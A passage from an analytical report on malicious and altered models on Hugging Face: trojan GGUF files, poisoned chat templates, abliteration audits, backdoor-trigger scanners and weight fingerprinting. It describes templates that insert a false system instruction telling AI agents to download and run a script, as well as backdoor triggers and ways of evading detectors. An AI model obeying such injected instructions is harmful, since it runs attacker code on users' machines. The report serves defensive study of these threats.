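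The attack did not involve the model's weights, so even a perfect pickle scanner would not have caught it. The program that sent out the stolen data was never in the repo, so antivirus software could not have found it there either. Taint analysis had a better chance of catching the script, because the script passed text from a website straight to a function that runs commands. HiddenLayer does not report whether any of Hugging Face's scanners flagged the script before the takedown.

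The repo reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and its evidence on the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repo, 657 had names that were either a first and last name with three digits or an adjective and noun with four. The evidence on the downloads is less direct, but Hugging Face counts requests from bots, so inflating the download count would not have been hard.

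The number of victims is unknown and could be far below 244,000, because a victim had to be a real person with a Windows computer who downloaded the repo and ran the script. The inflated figures probably caused harm by making the repo look popular, so more people saw it.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repos under that account with an almost identical script, all uploaded on 24 April, nearly two weeks before the discovery. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists their names, which refer to well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, in one case to a supposedly uncensored version. A search for exact duplicates would have missed the connection because the two scripts differed slightly. But both fetched their command from the same web address, so a platform that had caught one could have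 found the others by searching for that address.

### Five repos among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all GGUF models advertised as uncensored. By the following day, they had 2,428 downloads in total. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The two accounts used different attack methods.

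The account Mir2k published two models with a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in the part of the file that nothing reads. The models worked normally and at first had ordinary templates. On 26 November the account replaced both templates with ones containing a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If the user ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

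At least with Mir2k's models, the malware ran only if the user ran a command that the model printed, though press accounts disagree on this. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news report, says the malware runs once an application loads the new template. But Düzgün's own report says the template makes the model print a line "which a user may copy and run", and it describes no way for the template to run that line. Cornelißen says explicitly that loading the file is not enough, as does the Russian news article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*.

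Some of the confusion may come from timdedid's three models, whose attack might have worked without the user doing anything unusual. The models contained no trojan, but their templates targeted AI agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and carry out tasks on a computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), when a user's message contained the phrase "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. Cornelißen notes that this worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain a copy of the script, so nobody outside the attack knows what it did.

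Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, before anyone saw the method used. Researchers later tested the idea on 18 models and four programs for running them. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a poisoned template with a program attached to the model file and activated the template later.

Cornelißen dates Mir2k's uploads to 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics gives 14 and 16 November. On either account, because of that delay, a scanner that only read templates would have passed both models on the 25th. The arithmetic check on the file's length would have flagged them on the day they appeared. A platform that scans a repo only at upload would have missed the new templates.

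Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads, although the title of his report describes them as more than 2,400 victims. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and their new templates had been in place for only about a day when he took the figures. People who downloaded the models before the templates changed have the trojan on their disks, but not the instruction that would lead them to start it. Nobody has established how many computers the attackers infected, and the number may be small.

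All five repos were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, 黃's article for a Hong Kong news site, reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the 29th, when the download count had reached 2,807. The repos were downloaded 379 times after the warning was public, though some of those downloads may have come from researchers. On the same day, Cornelißen found another model from timdedid in Ollama's registry, with 173 downloads. He found that its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, matched that of one of the malicious files in Düzgün's report. Because this copy was identical, a registry that checked uploads against a shared list of hashes could have refused it automatically.

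### Names that look familiar

Both attacks depended on people choosing the wrong repo. The fake privacy filter had the same name as the real model, and only the account name was different. Mir2k also tried to take model names before the real developers used them. Cornelißen reports that the account had created twelve empty repos named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B. Anyone who searched for that name on release day might have found Mir2k's version first.

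*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that appeared in March 2026 and claimed to hold a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but held a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. It stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Checking whether the file was large enough to be the model described on its page would have exposed it, because 10.2 kilobytes can hold only about 5,000 weights at 16 bits each, and even a small language model has hundreds of millions.

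Most imitations are harder to separate from honest repos, because honest redistributors on Hugging Face, such as mradermacher, also post repos that share a name or a model card with a famous model from another account. A scanner would have to combine this similarity with other signs, such as a new account, a script that the original lacks, or a sudden rush of likes from accounts with machine-made names.

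These signs are also the only ones available when an attack involves no model. On 1 December 2026 JFrog reported 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that advertised cheats and automation tools for computer games. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes them as Spaces, which people usually use to demonstrate AI models but which can also show an ordinary website. The pages led to 1,559 repos on GitHub. JFrog followed one trail to an outside page that offered visitors a command to paste into Windows or an installer to download. The installer contained a program for stealing passwords and gaming accounts. JFrog has no count of victims.

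The attackers' latest wave began on the evening of 29 November, just after GitHub had removed about 500 repos from an earlier wave, along with their accounts. The attackers added roughly one repo every 30 seconds for 11 hours. The new GitHub accounts dated from mid-November, so the attackers had them ready before GitHub removed the previous batch. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog believes the attackers expected each page to survive only a couple of days. Hugging Face has since disabled the Spaces.

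A scanner for model files is of little use against this operation. The same accounts had 201 model repos, but some contained only the same advertisements and others were empty. The accounts' coordination exposed the operation. The GitHub accounts had exchanged about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or around 200 for each repo. On Hugging Face, 175 accounts held all 3,501 pages, about 20 each. A platform that noticed this coordination could remove the whole group at once. How quickly the attackers could make new pages would then matter less than how quickly they could acquire new accounts. Most of the Hugging Face accounts were created in 2025, but JFrog suspects that the attackers had hijacked some of them, so a rule against new accounts would not have been enough on Hugging Face.

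### How far to trust the result

The largest published count of suspicious files comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Roughly 1.3% of the models were flagged, with about seven issues per flagged model. Düzgün found one malicious repository in 655,000.

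The two results measure different things, so they don't conflict. An "unsafe or suspicious issue" can be a function that an attacker might use but that this uploader had a good reason to include. Düzgün counted repos that he judged to be actual attacks. All five were in GGUF, the format his tool is built for, so his scan doesn't indicate how many malicious pickle files exist. Protect AI's total is larger than the number of public repos that Düzgün found half a year later, so it may include deleted models or several versions of the same one.

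Still, the gap shows how hard automatic removal would be. Suppose a scanner caught all five of Düzgün's repos and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 3,270 false alarms, and only one alarm in 650 would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only five of the 3.27 million repos. A platform can manage 3,270 false alarms if people review them, but not if each one deletes somebody's model. This is a good reason to show users a warning on suspicious files and delete only those that a person has confirmed are malicious.

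Neither count gives a detection rate, since that would require knowing how many malicious files the scanners missed. The individual cases show that they do miss some. When halaali198 found the false Qwen2 model, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet examined the file. Users may easily overlook this difference. A file that is still in the queue, or is too large for the virus scan, has no warning because nobody has checked it.

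Attackers also fake evidence that a file is safe. On the download page that JFrog examined, they used a badge to claim that 72 antivirus programs had found nothing, but they provided no scan report. They also gave a checksum that matched the download, which proved only that visitors had received the file the attackers intended. A publisher's signature would at least show who released a file. Cornelißen advises starting from the developer's own website, recording the hash of a version that somebody has examined, and examining every new version.

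Düzgün has published his scanner, gguf-radar, for anyone to use. It finds hidden programs and suspicious templates in GGUF files, and can rebuild a file without them while leaving the weights unchanged. Because thescanner is only two days old, Cornelißen's advice to read its code first and run it in isolation is sensible; he had not tested it himself.

Pickle scanners, virus scanners and template checks look for code or instructions stored around a model's weights, but they don't test how the model behaves. Most of the uncensored models on Hugging Face may well contain no malicious code, and the same might be true of a model with a backdoor trained into its weights. Running Mir2k's models through gguf-radar would remove the trojan, but the cleaned copies would be as uncensored as before.

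## Can weights be screened for missing safeguards and hidden behaviour?

An examiner can look for missing safeguards or a backdoor by asking the model test questions, reading the numbers it computes while it runs, or comparing its weights with those of the original. In a small test, a combination of these methods did well at finding missing safeguards. Backdoor scans have also done well, but almost only on backdoors that researchers had planted.

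### Questions, activations and weights

The simplest test is to send the model harmful requests and see how it answers. A second model, called a guard, can grade the answers, so nobody has to read thousands of them. The examiner doesn't need the original model or any knowledge of the tested model's internal workings.

Test questions are far less useful against backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. But if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user's mistake. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and this phrase has four. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly 6 billion billion possible sequences of four. A tester trying phrases at random will almost certainly never find the right one.

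Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model passes on to the next. They can show how a model is treating a request before it begins its answer. Reading them requires running the model with access to its internals, which anyone who has downloaded the weights has.

An examiner can check a suspect model without running it, by subtracting its weights from the original's and studying the difference. This works only if the two models have the same design. Unless the examiner knows what a harmful change looks like, the difference shows only that someone changed the weights.

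### An audit for missing refusals

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) uses both activations and weights to audit a model for abliteration, a common way to make an uncensored model. In many models, harmful requests push the activations in a characteristic direction, which leads the model to refuse. Abliteration edits the weights to remove that direction. The audit looks for traces of this edit by comparing the suspect model with an attested reference.

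To find the refusal direction, Hurtado ran the reference on 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. Each harmless prompt had a similar topic to a harmful one and the same main verb, so that the difference would reflect refusal and not the subject. The audit then measures how far apart the two groups of prompts are along this direction, in roughly the middle third of the model's layers:

gap = average over the middle layers of (mean activations on harmful prompts − mean activations on harmless prompts) · refusal direction

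The dot means that only the part of the difference along the refusal direction counts. The activation signal is a ratio of two such gaps:

ρ = gap of the candidate ÷ gap of the reference

If the reference has a gap of 10 and the candidate has a gap of 9, ρ is 0.9 and the refusal mechanism is probably intact. If the candidate's gap is 1, ρ is 0.1 and the mechanism is mostly gone. Dividing by the reference's gap allows comparison between models from different families, whose activations can differ greatly in scale.

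The other signal comes from the weights, which a model stores in large tables called matrices. Subtracting the candidate's matrix from the reference's gives a matrix of changes. Any such matrix is a sum of independent parts that each act in one direction, and the sizes of these parts are called singular values (σ₁ is the largest, σ₂ the next, and so on). Hurtado takes the share of the total change that belongs to the largest part:

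E₁ = average over the examined matrices of σ₁² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

For example, if a matrix of changes has singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the share is 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. With a hundred equal singular values, the share is 1%. Abliteration usually concentrates its changes in one direction. In Hurtado's test, 90% of the uncensored models had an E₁ of at least 0.5, compared with 22% of the harmless ones.

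The activation gap misses some uncensored models because it measures only one direction, so it captures only part of the edit when a tool removes refusals along several. It is also less reliable for reasoning models, which generate written reasoning before answering. Their refusals may arise during that reasoning, after the point at the end of the prompt where the audit reads the activations. In both cases the weight changes remain concentrated, so E₁ is still high.

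E₁ has the opposite weakness and can flag harmless edits, because they can be concentrated too. Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again. The retrained model refused every harmful request in the test, while an abliterated copy without the retraining refused 12%. The retrained model's E₁ was still 1.0. E₁ can detect a concentrated edit in the weights, and the activations help to show whether that edit removed refusals.

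The audit converts each signal into standard deviations from the average of a comparison group (written z) and adds them:

score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

The minus sign is there because a low ρ suggests an uncensored model, as does a high E₁. Hurtado reports a correlation of −0.41 between the two signals, which means that they tend to agree. Hurtado presents this correlation as a sign that the signals complement each other, which they do because the agreement is only moderate, not because the correlation is negative.

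### How well the audit works

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless derivatives from four families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma and versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's models. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a random uncensored model has a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. To check the audit on unfamiliar models, Hurtado set the alarm threshold using three families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been left out once.

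| Signal | AUROC | Detection rate on unseen families | False positive rate on unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap (ρ) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Weight change in one direction (E₁) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

These are good results for a test that takes little compute, but they come from few models. A false positive rate of 0.11 among 37 harmless models is about four mistakes, and Hurtado's 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%. The term "unseen" is also slightly too strong, since two of the four families are versions of Qwen.

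The sample is small because the study used a single workstation, which could fully process only 71 of the 273 checkpoints in Hurtado's registry. Of the 71 processed, 57 were uncensored. The other 14 still refused harmful requests, and Hurtado left them out of the evaluation.

Leaving out models that somebody had tried and failed to uncensor probably made the test easier, because a platform would encounter many of them and the audit may well flag them. In one of Hurtado's experiments, an edit removed the wrong direction and the model kept refusing, but its E₁ was still 1.0. The 37 harmless models also included no quantised ones. Quantisation changes almost every weight slightly, and its effect on the false positive rate is unknown.

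Hurtado measured the audit's accuracy against a simpler test, which classified models as uncensored or not by sending them harmful requests and having a guard model grade the answers. A second guard from another developer agreed on 55 of 59 models, so the choice of guard doesn't seem to matter much. But the results can't show that examining a model's internals is more accurate than asking it questions, because the simpler test's classifications were treated as correct. The audit may be faster because it doesn't have to generate text, but Hurtado doesn't report the running times needed to check this.

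The audit fails if someone deliberately supplies a false reference model or trains a model to evade the detector. An honest mistake about the reference does less harm. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with its base model instead of the original chat model, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection.

### A million checkpoints

Suppose a platform audits 1,000,000 checkpoints and 0.4% of them, or 4,000, are uncensored. That share is roughly the number of models Garcia and colleagues counted (about 12,000) divided by the 3.27 million repos Düzgün scanned. The true share could be higher.

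With a detection rate of 0.90, the audit catches 3,600 of the uncensored models. With a false positive rate of 0.11, it also flags about 109,600 of the 996,000 others. Only about 3% of its alarms are correct. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.36%. A test with 37 harmless models can't establish a rate that low, because a single false positive would put the measured rate at 2.7%.

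A better option is to audit only models that are already suspicious because of their name, their uploader or their descent from a confirmed uncensored model. The table applies Hurtado's rates to each of these groups.

| Models audited | Number | Uncensored | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | about 109,600 | 3% |
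| One large redistributor's uploads | 26,000 | 364 | 328 | about 2,820 | 10% |
| Models with suspicious names or descriptions | 4,300 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 143 | 95% |
| Descendants of confirmed uncensored models | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 11 | 99% |

The redistributor is the smallest of the three that Garcia and colleagues singled out. The figures for names assume that a search finds three quarters of the uncensored models, roughly what Lin and colleagues found, and that 70% of its results are genuine, roughly what Garcia and colleagues found. The figures for descendants are invented for illustration.

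Filtering by name misses 1,000 of the 4,000 uncensored models before the audit begins, so the platform finds 2,700 instead of 3,600. It also selects the models that least need an audit, because their uploaders already label them as uncensored. An uploader's history and a model's lineage are more useful for finding unlabelled ones.

The 95% is probably too high as well, because it is based on the audit wrongly flagging 11% of the harmless models in every group. A model called "abliterated" that still refuses has usually had some edit, so the audit is more likely to flag it than an ordinary derivative. If the audit flagged half of the 1,300 harmless models with suspicious names, about 81% of the alarms would be correct, and human reviewers could still manage the list.

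The platform could also send harmful requests to every model that the audit flags and have a guard grade the answers. This would clear most false alarms without human work and require answers from about 113,000 models instead of a million. Hurtado likewise intends an alarm to lead to a review, not automatic rejection.

### What a backdoor scan looks for

An auditor checking for missing refusals knows which behaviour to look for, but a backdoor could make a model do almost anything. Most backdoor scans therefore try to reconstruct the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor. An examiner can then test the reconstructed trigger by typing it in and seeing what the model does.

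*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scanner, built at Microsoft. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, repeating this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often produces whole training examples, including the trigger.

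The scanner next collects strings that keep recurring in this output and tries each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives each string x a score:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal reply)

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights for the three terms, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how strongly the model connects the words of the prompt to the string. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how varied the model's possible outputs are, and it falls sharply if the trigger forces a particular reply. The last term is low if the string makes the model's usual reply unlikely.

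Finally, the scanner tests the ten strings with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it runs the model on 24 simple questions with and without each string. If a string makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The effect was weaker in some other models.

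Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two rival methods from 2025 did worse on the same models. BAIT found 77% of the backdoors in a group of models with 8 billion weights, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan found 42%, even though it requires the examiner to know what the backdoor does.

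The new scanner also requires some of this knowledge. It can search for the trigger without any assumption about the hidden behaviour, but its final step requires one. To catch the models that wrote insecure code, the researchers had to check the code for security flaws. Catching a backdoor that slightly biased a model's advice on voting or medicine would require a different check, which someone would first have to think of.

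The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is also weak evidence that the false positive rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The earlier example, with one backdoored model in a thousand, required a false positive rate below about 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take tests on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

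### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest effort to test backdoor scans was TrojAI, a programme the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that the teams settled on two approaches: looking for statistical oddities in the weights, and reconstructing the trigger.

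Inspecting the weights is fast and worked best on small models that the teams could compare with others. It became much less reliable as models grew. Khilar cites a similar result for poisoned adapters, where a weight-based detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. This is a serious limitation because 7 billion is an ordinary size for models people run at home.

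Trigger reconstruction needs more computing but held up better. In the programme's 2024 round on large language models, two teams reached an AUROC of 1.00. The organisers then tested the round's four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that a perfect score on one set of backdoors doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

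Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can have something like a backdoor by accident. For example, an image model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they usually stand on, so a patch of grass can mislead it. This shortcut is a real weakness, but nobody planted it, so a scanner that reports it as a backdoor raises a false alarm. Such false alarms occurred throughout the programme. The programme did not evaluate models with more than 7 billion weights, among other areas.

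Reading a language model's activations can also show when a known backdoor is active. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers to do this, and for half of the backdoors, the best classifier had an AUROC above 0.99. Training that classifier required examples that contained the trigger, so this method could help a company watch for a backdoor it already knows about, but not find an unknown one.

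### Harder triggers and missing originals

A trigger can be a topic or a writing style as well as a fixed phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) published about 800 backdoored models for testing scanners, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some respond to a single word or a phrase such as "the year is 2027". Others respond to any mention of Joe Biden or to a request written in Gen Z slang. One kind has no separate trigger and writes negatively about a certain person whenever that person comes up.

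The researchers assumed that the examiner knows which behaviour to worry about but has no clean original of the model to compare it with. Three methods that adjust an input step by step to provoke the behaviour never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. A much simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger stood out in this ranking wherever the backdoor worked well.

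This success depended on the trigger being on the list, where the researchers had put it. An examiner looking for a single-token trigger can try the whole vocabulary. Testing 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million answers for one model, and the same tokens form 576 million two-token combinations. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They suggest that a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak should be treated as suspect even if nobody can find its trigger.

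Triggers based on meaning are especially hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work them out from a model's internals when the hidden behaviour was already known, and succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a partial success with a 7-billion-weight model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top results were phrases about deployment, which would give an examiner a good clue but no proof, because none of them set off the backdoor.

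With a clean original, it may be possible to read a trigger from the weights alone. Khilar measured how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements were almost useless, because any further training of the same original tends to amplify the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token with its usual value in a handful of clean derivatives:

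z = (token's value in the suspect − its average in clean derivatives) ÷ its standard deviation in clean derivatives

For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one of which has 360 million weights. In a separate test, an improved version flagged none of six clean models. But the behaviour was artificial, and the results don't extend to models much larger than a billion weights. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

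| | Size of models | Triggers | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion weights | Fixed phrases | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Hughes and colleagues, word-by-word search | 1 billion to 70 billion | Words, phrases, topics and styles | Wherever the backdoor works well and the trigger is on the list | Not given as a single rate |
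| Khilar | Mainly about 360 million | Short phrases | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 in a separate test |

Mathematicians have shown that, for some kinds of models, an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical examination of the weights will reveal. The proofs apply when the attacker constructs the weights or controls the randomness in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that this guarantee does not extend to backdoors planted through poisoned training data. Almost all the backdoors in the tests above were planted this way. A scanner's success in those tests is therefore an encouraging sign that it can detect the most common kind of attack, but it is not evidence that the scanner can detect a backdoor built directly into the weights.

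No platform could run the more demanding scans on every model it hosts. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on the models with 270 million weights, it did not finish within 24 hours, because its running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. At one day each, a million models would take more than 2,700 machine-years. Microsoft's scanner avoids the calculations that need the most computing power, and the company recommends using it as one of several defences.

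### What a model is able to do

None of these methods measures a model's ability. An uncensored model with almost no knowledge of biology might get the same score in Hurtado's audit as one that could help an expert. Telling them apart requires testing their knowledge of biology and how well they can apply it.

The cheapest test is a quiz with fixed answers that a program can mark. Suppose 1,000 biology questions take ten minutes on a rented GPU that costs $3 an hour. Testing one model would then cost 50 cents, and a million would cost $500,000. A large platform could afford that, although the biggest models would cost more to test because they need several GPUs. But a quiz mostly measures knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that a model could guide somebody through practical work. A low score may only mean that the model refused to answer.

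A more convincing evaluation would have experts question the model at length, or compare people who use it with people who don't. If each evaluation cost $100,000, again an assumed figure, a million of them would cost $100 billion. Nobody could test every upload even at a hundredth of that price.

Most uploads don't need a separate evaluation. Compressing a model gives it no new knowledge, and Hurtado cites research suggesting that abliteration usually makes a model slightly less capable. Evaluating the original can therefore give a rough upper limit on the capabilities of its compressed and abliterated copies. If a hundred originals accounted for most of the capable models on a platform, evaluating them would cost $10 million at the same assumed price. Testers would have to remove the originals' refusals first, which is cheap, or they would underestimate what the copies can do.

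The upper limit no longer holds if somebody has trained a copy on new material, such as specialised biology data, or merged it with another model. Those copies need their own tests, and a platform could start with the largest ones. The platform also has to know which original each copy came from, and model cards often omit this.

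## How can an altered copy be traced to its source?

A platform can learn a good deal about thousands of copies by testing one original, but only if someone can establish which copies came from it. The evidence may be in the file, the uploader's description, the weights or the model's answers.

### Exact copies and declared parents

An unchanged copy is the easiest to trace. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody has found two different files that share one. Cornelißen needed only matching codes to recognise the malicious model in Ollama's registry.

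Any change to a file gives it a completely different hash. Quantisation rewrites almost every weight, so a quantised copy's hash can't be matched to the original's. Even a copy with identical weights can have a new hash, because the hash covers the whole file. When Mir2k replaced the chat templates in its two models, the hashes of both files changed but the weights did not. Hashing the weights separately would solve that problem, but Garcia and colleagues counted 8,164 compressed copies, and it wouldn't link any of them to their originals.

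The next place to look for an altered copy's source is the uploader's description, but this is often incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. Uploaders had left the licence field empty for more than half of the models. They had also left the field for how the model was made (by fine-tuning, merging, quantising and so on) empty for more than half.

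The field for the parent model may be filled in more often. Garcia and colleagues could not identify a base model for about 6% of their repositories, but the field was probably blank more often than that, because a repository's name or description can also reveal the parent. A completed field can also be wrong, and finding out how often would require independently testing each model's ancestry.

Some evidence of a model's source ends up in its repository without any effort from the uploader. Most language models on Hugging Face come with a configuration file, which the loading software needs to build the model before filling in the weights. The file for a model called rockchatbot names microsoft/DialoGPT-small, presumably its parent. Ajibode and colleagues found that these files also change in predictable ways when people make derivatives. General text-generation settings tend to disappear,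 and settings for a particular task or for quantisation appear.

Classifiers trained on these patterns and on the repos' tags filled in missing fields, which raised the number of chains with a method for every step from 31,795 to 131,788. Many of those methods are predictions, which is fine for deciding where to look. But anyone can edit a configuration file, so it is no more reliable than a model card when someone wants to hide where a model came from.

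### Comparing the weights

A model's weights normally start as random numbers, which training adjusts. A derivative instead starts from the original's finished weights, and further training usually leaves much of their arrangement in place. Two models trained separately would not be expected to end up with the same arrangement, even with the same design and training data. A fingerprint measures what remains of the original's arrangement in the derivative.

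The simplest fingerprinting method treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and calculates how closely two models' lists point in the same direction. This measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It works well on ordinary altered copies, but an adversary who knows the method can weaken this fingerprint and some others without ruining the model. Newer methods therefore try to measure properties that are harder to disguise.

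Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, compare the weights that control attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. Every layer has two tables of such weights, the query and key matrices. The method first works out which columns in one model correspond to which in the other. It does this with the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, because two models usually have many tokens in common. Then it measures whether rows that resemble each other in one model's matrix also resemble each other in the other's, and averages the results:

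similarity = average over all layers of (|query similarity| + |key similarity|) ÷ 2

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs, each an original model and a derivative. There were ten pairs for each of six kinds of change, including reinforcement learning, pruning (removing parts of the model) and extending a language model to handle images or sound. They also compared 90 pairs of unrelated models. Sixteen derivatives of two Llama 2 models scored between 96.6% and 99.99%, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%. AWM perfectly separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and each comparison took less than 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

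The margin was much narrower in the hardest cases. The published results imply a similarity of about 38% for a derivative of a Qwen model trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, and only about 4% for a model pruned from 8 billion weights to 1 billion. The 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models, so they are far from 90 independent trials. Even if they were independent, a test with no false alarms in 90 attempts could still wrongly flag 3% of unrelated pairs. The six changes did not include quantisation.

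Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, did test quantised copies. Their method uses a feature of nearly all language models, which consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Multiplying a block's outgoing weights by its incoming weights gives a square matrix M. In trained models the diagonal of this matrix is unusually strong. That is no use for establishing ancestry, because unrelated models have it too. A test based on the diagonal alone had an AUROC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the common part:

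R = M − (sum of M's diagonal ÷ d) × I

Here d is the number of rows in M, and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 1), its diagonal entries add up to 4. Dividing by d, which is 2, gives 2, and subtracting that from each diagonal entry gives R the rows (1, 1) and (0, −1). The method calculates R for every block, finds the best pairing of blocks between the two models, and averages the cosine similarity across the pairs.

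In a test on small language models with about 30 million weights, copies quantised to 8 or 6 bits scored 0.999. The lowest score for any derivative was 0.855, after pruning had removed 70% of the weights, and the highest for any unrelated model was 0.004. Thakur and Khoury also tested distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's output. The imitators scored about 0.002, so the method detects inherited weights rather than similar behaviour. That suits someone investigating a copied file, but a distilled model could have learned dangerous behaviour from the original and still score as unrelated.

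Full-sized models gave similar results. Compared with Llama 2, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another derivative, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same dimensions scored 0.0004 or less.

Many home users run 4-bit models, but Thakur and Khoury tested that precision only on tiny networks that don't process language. Their method also can't compare models with different numbers of layers, although AWM can. It sets the alarm threshold at the highest score among n known unrelated models, which guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 1 ÷ (n + 1), or one in eight for the seven models compared with Llama 2. The gap between 0.0004 and 0.336 gives much more reason to trust the method than this guarantee does.

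### Traces of the first random numbers

A model's weights can also show traces of the random numbers its training started from. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that even an untrained model predicts some tokens more often than others, and that these tokens depend on the seed. When they gave such a model random inputs, about 20% of the tokens accounted for the top predictions on 80% of the inputs.

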